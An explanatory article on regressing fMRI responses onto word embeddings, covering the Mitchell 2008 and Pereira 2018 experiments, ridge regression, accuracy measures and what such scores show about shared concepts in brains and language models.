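# Regressing fMRI responses onto word embeddings as a test of shared concepts in brains and language models

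## How brain responses are compared with word embeddings

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity across the whole brain through changes in blood oxygen. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that a computer program assigns to words after processing a large body of text. Since 2008, researchers have compared the two by scanning people as they think about words and fitting a linear formula that predicts the words' embeddings from the brain responses, or the reverse. They then test the formula on words they left out of the fitting, and its predictions are often better than chance.

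Some readers take that success as a sign that people and language models organise concepts alike. Some also hope the test could show whether a single direction inside a model, such as one that separates living from non-living things, has a counterpart in the human brain. How far the test supports either idea depends on which brain responses and word embeddings are compared and how researchers score the result.

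### What the scanner measures

Blood near active neurons usually gains oxygen, even though the neurons take more oxygen from it. According to *Uses, misuses, new uses and fundamental limitations of magnetic resonance imaging*, signalling between neurons releases substances that widen the small vessels, and the extra blood flow normally more than replaces the extra oxygen consumed. The scanner detects this rise in oxygenation, which researchers call the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

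A scan divides the brain into small blocks, called voxels, and records one number per voxel at each time point. *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance* estimates that a one-cubic-millimetre voxel contains 1–2 million neurons and other cells. Experiments on word meaning often use larger voxels. In *A Neurosemantic Theory of Concrete Noun Representation*, Just, Cherkassky and colleagues (2010) used voxels measuring 3.125 by 3.125 by 5 millimetres, which would each contain about 50–100 million cells at the same density. The signal is also slow, so to get one response to one word, they waited four seconds after the word appeared and averaged the images from the next four seconds.

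Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, reviews experiments that recorded electrical activity and fMRI together in monkeys' visual cortex. The BOLD signal that fMRI measures followed the input to a region and the processing within it more closely than the spikes that its main output neurons sent on. In some cases, the signal stayed strong when there was no spiking. Logothetis concludes that fMRI may not distinguish excitation from inhibition. Where only a few neurons carry a function, slow influences such as attention and arousal may dominate the signal.

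fMRI can miss distinctions between concepts that individual neurons make. Suppose half the neurons in a voxel respond to animals and the other half respond equally strongly to tools. The voxel's measured response would be the same for both, so no regression on that voxel could tell them apart. Failure to find a concept in fMRI is therefore weak evidence that the brain lacks it.

### Embeddings, hidden states and concept directions

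Word embeddings build on an old observation in linguistics that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation* (Pereira, Lou and colleagues, 2018) describes the two methods that did best at predicting human judgements about words. Both use counts of which words occur near each other, typically within a sentence or a window of 5–10 words, over tens of billions of words of text, and both represent each word as a vector of 300 numbers. Word2vec adjusts the vectors until the average vector of the surrounding words predicts the word in the middle. GloVe derives its vectors directly from a normalised table of co-occurrence counts.

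Nobody decides in advance what each of the 300 numbers in a word's vector represents. The useful information is mostly in which vectors point in similar directions. This is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

An embedding of this kind is fixed, so "bank" gets the same list of numbers whether the text is about rivers or loans. A modern language model also begins with a fixed vector for each word or word fragment, but it then recomputes the vector layer by layer, mixing in information from the surrounding text. The vector at a given layer is called a hidden state, and "bank" has a different one after "river" than after "savings". *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions’ Sensitivity to Semantics, Syntax* compares the two kinds of model using data from 51 people. It measures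 how much vectors from GloVe and from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, improve the prediction of each voxel's response over a baseline of sound energy, word onsets and word frequency. Most of the older experiments used fixed vectors, so their findings do not automatically apply to hidden states.

In either kind of space, a concept direction is a direction along which one concept varies. A simple way to find one for animacy is to subtract the average vector of many tool nouns from the average vector of many animal nouns. A new word's animacy score is the dot product of its vector with this difference. The direction rarely aligns with any single one of the 300 dimensions. It also reflects other differences between the two lists, such as animals generally being softer than tools and harder to hold in one hand. Models may also store more concepts than their space has dimensions (superposition),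 in which case the concept directions overlap.

### Fitting the map

Decoding means predicting model vectors from brain responses. With 300-number embeddings, it takes 300 regressions, each predicting one number from all the voxels. Encoding predicts brain responses from model vectors, with one regression per voxel that uses all the model's numbers. A typical data set has about 100,000 voxels, according to *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025). An encoding model produces a map of where in the brain the model's numbers help prediction, while a decoder produces a vector that you can compare with the vector for any word in the vocabulary.

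Both assume that a linear formula is enough to connect the two spaces, which Abdou (2022) calls a "linking hypothesis" in *Connecting Neural Response measurements & Computational Models of language*. The formula should be kept simple because, with a flexible enough one, a computer can tell from a photograph's pixels that it shows an animal, even though pixels are not organised by animacy.

The usual choice for decoding is ridge regression. Let X be a table of brain responses with one row per training word and one column per voxel, and let z be the column of values that those words have on one embedding dimension. The decoder for that dimension is a list of weights b, one per voxel, and a constant b₀, which together minimise

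‖Xb + b₀ − z‖² + λ‖b‖²

The left-hand term is the sum of the squared errors, and the right-hand term is a penalty, λ times the squared length of b, that discourages large weights. Pereira and colleagues set λ separately for each dimension, using only the training words.

A small example shows how the penalty shrinks predictions. Suppose one voxel responds to three words with −1, 0 and 1, and the target values are −2, 0 and 2. Both sets average zero, so b₀ is zero, and the squared error is 2(b − 2)². Without a penalty, the best weight is 2, which reproduces the targets. With λ = 2, the best weight is the one that minimises 2(b − 2)² + 2b², which is b = 1. The predictions are then −1, 0 and 1, which are half the size of the targets but in the same order.

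Deliberately fitting the training words less closely helps because real data have far more voxels than words. fMRI is noisy, so each word must be presented several times, and the signal smears over time, so the presentations must be spaced apart. Pereira and colleagues explain that one session yields a few hundred words at most, compared with roughly 50,000 voxels of grey matter. With more weights than words, infinitely many lists of weights generally fit the training data perfectly.

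If the example had a second voxel with the same responses, −1, 0 and 1, weights of 2 and 0 would fit exactly, but so would 1 and 1, or 101 and −99. With the last pair, noise of 0.1 in the first voxel's response to a new word would change the prediction by about 10. The penalty prevents such large weights, and with λ = 2 it gives each voxel a weight of two-thirds. It also makes the size of a voxel's weight depend partly on which other voxels resemble it, so the weights are a poor guide to where in the brain the information is.

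### Scoring the map

A perfect fit to the training words is easy to achieve, so only performance on held-out words or concepts, whose brain data were not used to fit the map, counts as evidence. The test words must also be left out of the preliminary steps. If a researcher selects the most informative voxels using data that include the test words, those words have already influenced the map.

Pairwise accuracy is the most common score. Researchers decode a vector for each of two held-out words, then compute the four similarities between the two decoded vectors and the two text vectors. Pereira and colleagues counted a pair as correct if the highest of the four similarities was between a decoded vector and the text vector for the same word. The score is the share of correct pairs, and chance is 0.5.

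To compute rank accuracy, researchers sort all the candidate words by their similarity to a decoded vector and record the rank of the correct word. With N candidates, the score is 1 − (rank − 1)/(N − 1), which is the share of wrong candidates that rank below the correct word. The score is 1 for first place, 0 for last and 0.5 on average for guessing. A correct word ranked 26th out of 101 scores 0.75. With a vocabulary of 30,000, the same score means that about 7,500 wrong words rank above the correct one.

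Either score can be well above chance even when the decoded vector is far from its target, because the vector only has to be closer to the right word than to the alternatives. A high score therefore doesn't show that a sentence can be read out from brain responses. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) argues that picking a candidate, reconstructing a meaning and transcribing exact words need different tests, even when all three produce text.

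Researchers also estimate the noise ceiling, which is the best score any model could reach given how reliably the brain response repeats. They show the same material several times and measure what fraction of a voxel's variance is consistent across the repeats. An encoding model makes the same prediction every time, so it cannot explain the remaining variance. If 40% of a voxel's variance is consistent and a model explains 20% of the total variance, the model has explained half of what it could.

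Studies often report pairwise accuracies without a ceiling, so it is unclear whether the errors come from the vectors or the scans. The scans may well be the source. Abdou cites a 2013 critique by Bullinaria and Levy, who found that studies of this kind were limited mainly by voxel patterns that were not distinct enough between words.

### Nouns, verbs and the first predictions

Earlier imaging work had catalogued which patterns of brain activity go with tools, buildings or animals. In *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*, Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008) more ambitiously tried to use encoding to predict the brain image for a noun that their model had no scans of.

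Nine people saw each of 60 nouns six times, along with a picture. The nouns came from 12 categories, such as insects, vegetables and vehicles, with five nouns in each. The researchers represented each noun with 25 numbers instead of a modern embedding. Each number measured how often the noun occurred with one of 25 hand-picked verbs of perception and action, including "eat", "push", "ride" and "fear", in a trillion-word collection of text. They rescaled the numbers so that every noun's vector had length 1. "Celery", for example, scored 0.84 on "eat". They then predicted each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the 25 numbers, fitting the weights separately for each voxel and each person. They needed no ridge penalty because there were fewer weights to fit than the 58 nouns they trained on.

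They left out two nouns at a time, predicted the brain image for each, and checked whether the predictions matched the correct scans better than the swapped ones. The comparison used the 500 voxels with the most stable responses. Over all 1,770 pairs, accuracy ranged from 0.68 to 0.85 across the nine people, with a mean of 0.77. An accuracy of 0.62 was enough to be statistically significant for a single person. Accuracy was lower for people who moved their heads more (correlation −0.66), so some of the errors come from the quality of the scans.

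Only 120 of the 1,770 test pairs matched nouns from the same category, so the 0.77 accuracy mostly measures how well the model tells categories apart. On same-category pairs, such as celery and corn, accuracy fell to 0.62. But the model did better than category knowledge alone would allow. Accuracy was still 0.70 when Mitchell and colleagues removed every noun in both test words' categories from training, so that the model had to tell celery from airplane without training on any vegetables or vehicles. They also ranked 1,001 candidate words against the scan of a left-out noun. The average score was 0.72, which puts the correct word at around 280th place.

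The researchers then replaced the verbs with random words, drawing 115 sets of 25 fairly common words and refitting the model for each set. The random sets averaged 0.60 and the best reached 0.68, so the chosen verbs captured something that random words did not. But 0.60 is also above chance, which means that features nobody would propose as a theory of meaning can still predict brain images to some degree. Readers should compare a modest above-chance score with that baseline before treating it as a discovery about concepts.

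Because each dimension had a readable name, the researchers could also look at the brain pattern for each one. The pattern for "eat" included a region that other researchers had linked to taste. The pattern for "push" included an area associated with planning movements, and the pattern for "run" included one involved in seeing bodies move. These results address an early version of the question about concept directions. They are encouraging, but the evidence is loose because the researchers matched verbs to regions after seeing the maps, some of the matches for other verbs held in only some of the participants, and the patterns also included frontal areas with no direct sensory or motor role.

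The pictures are another concern because a picture of celery evokes a response to its shape and shading as well as to the idea of celery. Just and colleagues ran a follow-up with only printed words, using 60 nouns from the same 12 categories and 11 participants. They also reversed the order of the analysis, starting with a factor analysis of the brain data and then naming the main dimensions manipulation, shelter and eating. They checked those names against people's ratings of the nouns and against text statistics.

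Others soon reversed the 2008 design by decoding word representations from the scans. Abdou's survey credits Palatucci and colleagues (2009) with this approach, which Pereira and colleagues later used with GloVe vectors and 180 concepts.

### Four claims that a good score may be taken to support

Interpretability researchers, who study what the internal states of AI models represent, often name a direction inside a model by looking at examples. If the texts that score high on it all mention animals, they might call it "animacy". But these examples can't show that the model draws the line where people do. The direction might instead represent "things that move by themselves", which fits cats and horses just as well but includes robots and excludes corals. Independent evidence that a model's concepts match ours would justify more trust in human labels for its internal states, especially on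 inputs that nobody has checked. Brain data seem a promising source of such evidence because the person who chose the label had no influence on the data.

What a good regression score contributes depends on which of four claims one has in mind. Each asks for more than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the brain responses and the model's vectors share information, meaning that both vary with some of the same facts about words. This claim requires above-chance prediction on held-out concepts. Dupré la Tour and colleagues accept the inference from such prediction to shared information, writing that "some information" in the features is also present in brain activity. *An fMRI Dataset for Concept Representation with Semantic Feature Annotations* draws a similar conclusion from decoders that performed above chance in every participant.

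Identifying which information brain responses and word embeddings share also requires controls. In data from people watching film clips, Dupré la Tour and colleagues show that labels for the objects and actions on screen predict responses even in early visual cortex, because what is on screen correlates with how the picture moves. Once they add measurements of motion to the model, the labels contribute only in visual areas that respond to particular categories.

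Shared similarity structure means that concepts close together in the model are also close together in the brain, and concepts far apart in the model are also far apart in the brain. Pairwise accuracy does not establish this, because each decoded vector could be nearest to its own word even if the decoded vectors for "dog" and "hammer" were closer together than those for "dog" and "cat". Testing for shared structure requires comparing the full table of similarities between concepts, on held-out data. The similarities must also match within categories, since a coarse split between animals and artefacts can produce a respectable correlation by itself.

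A claim that brains and language models share a direction is about a single concept. For example, the model's animacy direction might correspond to a pattern of brain response that also tracks animacy. High overall similarity between embeddings and brain responses isn't enough to show this, because distances in a 300-dimensional space add up contributions from many directions. If one direction is missing from the brain data, the total may hardly change.

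Because the decoders are linear, adding up the voxel weights for the 300 embedding dimensions in the proportions that define the animacy direction gives a voxel pattern for that direction. The same method gives a pattern for a random direction, so having a matching pattern is not enough to show that brains and language models share the concept of animacy. The pattern must also predict animacy in held-out concepts where its usual correlations with size, familiarity and other properties are reversed, and it must do so better than the patterns for rival directions.

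The strongest claim is shared use, meaning that the model and the brain both rely on the direction in the same kind of way, for example to work out what a thing can do. This claim makes sense only for hidden states, because a GloVe vector is an entry in a table and takes part in no further computation. To support it, researchers would have to shift a hidden state along the animacy direction and find that the model's treatment of the thing changes as it should. They would also have to change the corresponding brain response and find that people's judgements change with it. Fitting a regression to recorded scans involves neither intervention, so even a high score is not enough to support the claim.

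## Decoding word vectors from brain responses: Pereira and colleagues, 2018

The 60 nouns in the 2008 experiment all named concrete things. Pereira and colleagues wanted a decoder that would work for almost any meaning, including abstract ones, and generalize from single words to whole sentences. A basic English vocabulary has about 30,000 words, but they could scan people's responses to only a few hundred, so they first had to choose which words to show.

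### Choosing 180 words

Pereira and colleagues sorted 29,805 words into 200 clusters using the words' GloVe vectors. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of words, then used these similarities to give each word a new vector of 100 numbers, so that two words lie close together when they resemble the same other words. They grouped the new vectors with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. An earlier run of k-means directly on the GloVe vectors had produced many clusters with no recognisable theme. They chose 200 clusters because no more words would fit into one scanning session with up to six repetitions each.

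The median cluster held 150 words. Some clusters matched familiar categories such as dwellings or body parts, while others contained words for virtues or manners of speaking. The researchers dropped 20 clusters, which mostly contained rare, unrelated words or very common, uninformative ones. They picked one word by hand from each of the other 180, usually the natural name of the group or a typical member. This gave 128 nouns, 22 verbs, 23 adjectives, 6 adverbs and 1 function word. The list includes "seafood", "cockroach", "table", "obligation", "willingly" and "argumentatively". Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) reprint it in full in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*.

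A decoder can learn a dimension only if the training words vary along it. Pereira and colleagues therefore counted, for each dimension, how many of the 180 words had an absolute value in the top 10% of the vocabulary. Every dimension had at least five such words, and the median was 16. This is adequate coverage, but a random draw of 180 words would average 18 per dimension. The benefit of clustering is a wide spread of topics, which this count doesn't measure.

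Choosing words this way also removes some hard distinctions from the test. No two of the 180 words come from the same cluster, so the decoder never has to tell "nest" from "beak", which are both in the "bird" cluster. But some clusters are close in meaning, so the list still contains similar pairs such as "illness" and "disease" or "dinner" and "dessert".

### Three ways of showing a word

Sixteen people took part, each in three two-hour sessions. Most English words have several meanings, so the researchers always showed a word in a context that picked out one of them. The word appeared in bold in a sentence in one session, with a picture in another, and in a "word cloud" with five other words from its cluster in the third. The researchers asked participants to think about the word's meaning in that context. Each display lasted three seconds, with two seconds between displays. Each word appeared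 four to six times per session, each time with a new sentence, a new picture or a new arrangement of the same cloud.

The contexts affect what the scores mean. The cloud for "bird" consisted of "nest", "flock", "beak", "winged" and "mating", whose GloVe vectors are all similar to that of "bird". Of the 1,080 sentences, 1,001 also contained at least one other representative word from the same cluster. A person's response to "bird" was therefore partly a response to its neighbours in GloVe space. This probably makes the right region of the space easier to decode than it would be from the word alone, and it means that a decoded vector reflects the topic of a cluster as much as one particular word.

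Pereira and colleagues combined the repetitions into one brain image per word for each kind of presentation. For some analyses they also averaged each word's three images into one.

### From brain image to decoded vector

For each person, the researchers trained a decoder on 170 words and tested it on the other 10. They did this 18 times with different test words, so that each word was tested once.

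In each fold, Pereira and colleagues first selected 5,000 of the roughly 50,000 grey-matter voxels, using only the 170 training words and not the ten test words. For each voxel, they used ridge regression to predict each of the 300 GloVe dimensions from the responses of that voxel and its 26 immediate neighbours. They made these predictions by cross-validation within the training words and correlated them with the true values. They scored the voxel by its highest correlation on any dimension and used the 5,000 best-scoring voxels in the decoder.

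Because the score is a maximum, a voxel can qualify by tracking one dimension well even if it is useless for the other 299. All 300 regressions then used the same 5,000 voxels. Pereira and colleagues expected that choosing voxels separately for each dimension would improve the results, but preferred to keep the first version simple.

The researchers then fitted the 300 ridge regressions, each with its own λ, to those voxels and used them to decode a vector for each test word. After 18 rounds, they had 180 decoded vectors for each person, each from a decoder that hadn't been trained on that word. They trained and tested each decoder on the same person, so the results don't depend on different people having matching voxel patterns.

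### Accuracy on held-out words

With the averaged images, mean pairwise accuracy over all 16,110 pairs of words was 0.77, which was statistically significant for each of the 16 people. Images from the picture condition alone gave 0.73, again significant for everyone. Accuracy was 0.69 for sentences, significant for 10 people, and 0.64 for word clouds, significant for 7. Pairs that share a word are not independent, so the researchers used a strict significance test that treated the 16,110 comparisons as if there were only 180.

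The averaged images combine three times as many scans, so part of their advantage comes from lower noise. Averaging also weakens any effects specific to one kind of display. The mean of 0.77 equals the one from 2008, and the 2018 experiment also included verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns, but the two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

Mean rank accuracy on the averaged images was 0.74. With 180 candidates, this means that (rank − 1)/179 = 0.26, so the decoder ranked the correct word about 48th on average, not that it named 74% of the words correctly. Guessing would rank the correct word about 90th. A decoder that always ruled out 85 of the wrong words and then guessed among the remaining 95 would get the same score. The score is clear evidence that the decoder recovered information about the word, but far from enough to identify it.

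### How much depends on the pictures

Pictures gave the best score of the three presentations, which revives the worry about the 2008 experiment that the decoder may pick up what a picture looks like. Oota, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-view Brain Decoding*, tested this with data from 11 of the participants. They trained a decoder on one kind of presentation and tested it on held-out concepts in another. These are the pairwise accuracies for GloVe vectors:

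| Trained on | Tested on pictures | Tested on sentences | Tested on word clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Sentences | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Word clouds | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

The decoder trained on sentences scored 0.71 on responses to pictures, slightly more than on responses to sentences. Its training data included no pictures, so it can't have relied on their shapes or colours. The decoder trained on pictures fell from 0.74 to 0.65 when tested on sentences, which suggests that some of what it had learned was specific to pictures. Consistent with this, about 54% of the selected voxels lay in the brain's visual network when Oota and colleagues trained on pictures, compared with 16% when they trained on sentences.

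The presentations still shared one visual feature, the bold word on the screen. Common words tend to be short, and word embeddings partly reflect how common a word is, so the look of the printed word could contribute a little to all nine scores.

### From single words to sentences

In two more ambitious experiments, Pereira and colleagues applied a decoder trained only on the 180 words to brain responses from people reading sentences. Experiment 2 used 96 short passages, four on each of 24 topics. The passages on musical instruments, for example, were about the clarinet, the accordion, the piano and the violin. Experiment 3 used 72 passages on 24 other topics, such as skiing, gambling and dreams. The funding agency had designed these passages, and the researchers ran the experiment only after handing over their decoder, so they could not have tuned it to the material.

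Eight of the original participants took part in experiment 2 and six in experiment 3. Pereira and colleagues used the word-decoding results to decide whom to scan first, so the sentence scores probably overstate what the method would achieve with an average person.

Participants read each passage three times, one sentence at a time. The target for each sentence was the average of the GloVe vectors of its content words. This average ignores word order, so "the nurse thanked the doctor" and "the doctor thanked the nurse" have the same target. Success on this test is therefore evidence that brain responses carry information about a sentence's topics, but it doesn't show how the brain combines words into a statement.

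The researchers compared pairs of sentences at three levels of difficulty. The easiest pairs combined sentences from different topics, such as one about an accordion and one about a butterfly. Harder pairs came from different passages on the same topic, such as one about an accordion and one about a clarinet, and the hardest came from a single passage. In experiment 2, the median correlation between the text vectors of the two sentences was −0.03 for the easiest pairs, 0.22 for the harder pairs and 0.42 for the hardest. In experiment 3, the corresponding values were −0.03, 0.34 and 0.45.

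Accuracy fell as the sentences became more alike, from 0.81 to 0.70 and 0.68 in experiment 2 and from 0.85 to 0.75 and 0.70 in experiment 3. Every participant was above chance at every level. The result for sentences from the same passage is the most impressive of the three, because telling apart two sentences about accordions takes more than recognising the topic. It is also the most open to other explanations. Pereira and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on how much two sentences differed in their number of content words, but that check doesn't cover differences in the sentences' position within the passage.

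In another test, the researchers ranked the whole vocabulary of about 30,000 words by similarity to each decoded vector and noted the best rank of any content word in the sentence. The median score was 0.96 in both experiments, or about 1,200th place. Random rankings also scored high, with medians of 0.86 and 0.88, because each sentence has several content words and only the best-ranked one counts.

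The top of the ranking is more informative. For 24% of sentences in experiment 2 and 33% in experiment 3, at least one word from the sentence ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary, or about 300 words. With five content words per sentence, chance would produce this for about 5% of sentences. The decoder often finds the approximate meaning, but it ranks hundreds of other words about as highly.

The results did not depend much on using GloVe. Accuracy was similar with word2vec vectors and with skip-thought vectors, which have 4,800 numbers and come from a network trained to reconstruct the sentences before and after a given one. This robustness is reassuring about the decoder, but it also means that a good score is weak evidence for one model over another. Gauthier and Ivanova (2018) make that objection in *Does the brain represent words?*, after trying models with quite different purposes.

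### Where in the brain the information is

Pereira and colleagues then checked which parts of the brain the decoder had used, looking at four large networks. The language network responds more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. The default mode network is linked to processing meaning, the task-positive network to attention, and the visual network to seeing and recognising objects. The team also retrained the decoder on voxels from one network at a time and repeated the sentence tests.

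| | Whole brain | Language | Default mode | Task-positive | Visual | Rest of brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of voxels | ~50,000 | 4,670 | 6,490 | 11,630 | 8,170 | ~20,000 |
| Share of the 5,000 selected voxels | 100% | 21% | 15% | 23% | 19% | 22% |
| **Experiment 2** | | | | | | |
| Different topics | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Same topic, different passages | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
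| Same passage | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Rank accuracy (384 sentences) | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| **Experiment 3** | | | | | | |
| Different topics | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Same topic, different passages | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Same passage | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Rank accuracy (243 sentences) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

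The selected voxels are spread fairly evenly, but the networks differ in size. About 22% of the language network's voxels were selected, compared with 10–12% in the other three networks and 5–6% in the rest of the brain. The language network also gave the best accuracy of any single network in every row. It was at a disadvantage because it has fewer than 5,000 voxels, so the decoder had to use nearly all of them, including the uninformative ones.

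Pereira and colleagues conclude that information about meaning is distributed over several networks. They also infer that the decoded information is not mainly visual, since most of the selected voxels lie outside the visual areas. This second conclusion seems right for the decoder as a whole. The accuracies support it better than the voxel counts do, because the visual network had the lowest accuracy on every measure.

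Even so, the visual network reached 0.65 and 0.69 on sentences from different topics, with no pictures on the screen. Participants may have imagined what they read, or other areas may have sent signals about meaning back to visual areas. The appearance of the text may also have helped.

A reanalysis of the word data by Ryskina and colleagues suggests that the visual areas differ from one another. They measured how consistently each voxel responded to the same concepts across sentences, pictures and word clouds. For each voxel, they listed the average response to each of the 180 words in each format, then averaged the correlations between the three lists. Consistent voxels clustered in the left temporal lobe, the left inferior frontal lobe and a visual region on the underside of the brain. The visual region appears to carry some information about a concept regardless of how it is presented.

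Ryskina and colleagues then used hidden states from language models to predict brain responses in 360 areas. Predictions were better in areas with more consistent voxels. Across areas, consistency and prediction accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds, but only 0.17 for pictures, because models that take images as input also predicted responses in a group of visual areas with low consistency. Ryskina and colleagues infer that these visual areas encode images but not necessarily concepts. A good score from the visual network could therefore reflect areas with high consistency or areas with low consistency.

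Decoding from many networks is also weaker evidence about concepts than it may seem. Decoding from each network alone works nearly as well as decoding from the whole brain, so much of the information must be redundant. Every network may hold a detailed representation of meaning, or a few broad properties, such as how concrete or emotional a word is, may affect activity in most of the brain. Those properties would help separate words from different clusters in most networks, so the scores for each network are consistent with both explanations.

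### The core assumption and the four claims

Pereira and colleagues explicitly assumed that variation along each dimension of the semantic space corresponds to variation in the pattern of brain activity. If that holds, a decoder trained on words that cover every dimension could in principle recover any meaning that a vector can express.

However, the dimensions of GloVe have no special status, because rotating the whole space would give 300 new dimensions without changing the similarity between any two words. A natural reading of the assumption is therefore that brain activity varies along any direction in the space, including one for animacy.

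The accuracies do not test this assumption separately for each direction. Suppose a decoder recovered 30 of the 300 dimensions perfectly and learned nothing about the rest. For the other 270, ridge regression would predict roughly the average value, which is zero after centring. If all dimensions vary about equally, the decoded vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.32 (the square root of 30/300) with its own text vector and about zero with the vector of an unrelated word. Pairwise accuracy on unrelated words would be almost perfect even though the decoder missed nine-tenths of the dimensions. Real decoders are noisier, but the example shows that even a score far above 0.77 would leave open whether any given direction has a counterpart in the brain. Pereira and colleagues note that decoding quality varied between dimensions.

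The experiment firmly supports one of the four claims, that brain responses and word vectors share information. Decoders predicted held-out words above chance in all 16 people, and they also worked on sentences that the researchers had not used in training. It is less certain what the shared information consists of.

Pereira and colleagues offer one piece of direct evidence for shared similarity structure. For every pair of sentences, they correlated the decoded vector of one with the text vector of the other, then checked whether this correlation was higher when the two text vectors were similar. The correlation between the two sets of similarities averaged 0.32 across participants in experiment 2 and 0.39 in experiment 3, or roughly 10% and 15% of the variance.

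Part of this agreement could come from topics alone. A decoder that returned only the average vector for a sentence's topic would also produce a positive correlation, and a single correlation over all pairs doesn't distinguish this from finer structure. The analysis also compares decoded vectors only with text vectors, not with one another. Minnema and Herbelot (2019), in *From Brain Space to Distributional Space*, measured how well a decoder's predicted space as a whole matched the text-derived space, and the match was unexpectedly poor.

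A fitted map can impose some of the model's structure on its output, so comparing the two spaces without one is useful. Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024) did so in *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*. They computed the distance between each pair of the 180 concepts, both in the brain responses and in each of ten models, and correlated the two sets of distances. For words in sentences, no model's correlation exceeded 0.10 in the language network. With pictures, four models trained on both images and text exceeded 0.3. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the generally higher correlations with pictures to a stronger signal, since different people's responses to the pictures also agreed better.

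GloVe outperformed much larger text-only models in the language network when the words came with pictures. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest this is probably because Pereira and colleagues had used GloVe to choose the words. The evidence for shared similarity structure is thus positive but weak, and noise in the scans makes it hard to tell how weak the underlying match is.

The experiment doesn't test the other two claims. Pereira and colleagues did not examine a direction for any named concept, let alone compare it with rival directions. Fixed GloVe vectors can't show shared use.

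### The same method with other words and people

*An fMRI Dataset for Concept Representation with Semantic Feature Annotations* describes a repeat of the word experiment in Chinese with nearly four times as many words. The researchers used a thesaurus that arranges 77,343 Chinese words by meaning in a five-level hierarchy. They picked the most frequent word in each third-level category, which gave 672 words. Eleven people saw every word six times, each time with a different picture. The decoder again used ridge regression on the 5,000 most informative voxels, and its pairwise accuracy was above chance for every participant with every type of embedding tested.

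This is a useful check because the words were chosen using a thesaurus rather than an embedding, so the basic result doesn't depend on selecting words to suit GloVe. But every display included a picture, so the experiment repeats only the presentation that was easiest to decode in 2018. It therefore can't separate the concept from the look of the pictures, which the comparison between pictures and sentences did.

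Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MulCogBench*, analysed the Chinese and English word data side by side. They predicted the response to each word from a sum of the responses to all the other words, weighted by how similar their model vectors were to that word's vector. This step needs no fitted regression weights. The predictions correlated with the real responses in both languages. Hidden states from BERT and GPT-2 did no better than word2vec in either language, although they did beat GloVe in English. Zhang and colleagues had first chosen voxels by how well their responses predicted embeddings, apparently without holding out any words, so the agreement between the languages is more informative than the size of the correlations.

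More recent work has moved from single words to stories and from one language to several. *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026) tests decoding between English, Chinese and French, using only one of 400 brain regions at a time. It still scores decoding by how well the decoder chooses between two candidates.

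## How far decoding reaches concepts left out of training

Testing a decoder on held-out words dates from 2009, when Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues described in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* how a program could recognise a word from a brain image without having seen any scans for that word. They called this "zero-shot learning" because the program gets no training examples of what it has to recognise.

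### Recognising a word without scans of it

The decoder first predicts a list of properties from the brain image, then looks up the word whose known properties match best. Suppose the list for animals has five yes-or-no properties: furry, has a tail, breathes underwater, carnivorous and slow-moving. The code for "dog" is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. If the decoder has learned to detect fur and tails from scans of people thinking about other animals, it may produce a similar code when someone thinks of a dog, and the lookup then returns "dog". Speech recognition programs use phonemes in a similar way to recognise words that were not in their training recordings.

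Palatucci and colleagues proved that this works for yes-or-no properties and linear classifiers under certain conditions. One is that the codes on the list differ enough from each other. In the example, "wolf" has the same code as "dog", so even a perfect decoder couldn't tell them apart. "Goldfish" differs from "dog" in three properties, so the decoder can get one wrong and still choose correctly between them.

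The other condition concerns the amount of training data. If the decoder may get each property wrong with probability at most ε, the number of training examples that guarantees this is

(1/ε) × [4 log(2/δ) + 8(d + 1) log(13/ε)]

where d is the number of voxels and δ is the accepted risk that training fails to reach the target. With 500 voxels and ε = 0.1, the formula asks for roughly 200,000 examples or more. The experiment had 58. The formula covers the worst case, so a decoder may do well with far less data, but the proof offers no assurance about real fMRI studies.

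Palatucci and colleagues reused the 2008 scans of nine people and 60 nouns. They fitted ridge regressions from 500 voxels, with a single λ for all properties, and tried two sets of properties. One set counted how often each noun occurred near the 5,000 most frequent words in a large collection of text. The other came from online workers, who answered 218 questions such as "is it man-made?" and "can you hold it?" on a five-point scale. Palatucci and colleagues then left two nouns at a time out of training and checked which of those nouns each decoded vector was closer to. Accuracy averaged 80.9% with the human ratings and 69.7% with the text counts.

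They also tried to pick each left-out noun from 941 candidates. With the human ratings, the right noun ranked first in 26 of 540 attempts, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Many of the errors were close. For one participant's "celery" scan, the top five words were "beet", "artichoke", "grape", "cabbage" and "celery". Decoding usually worked well for animals, foods and tools, but often poorly for furniture and insects.

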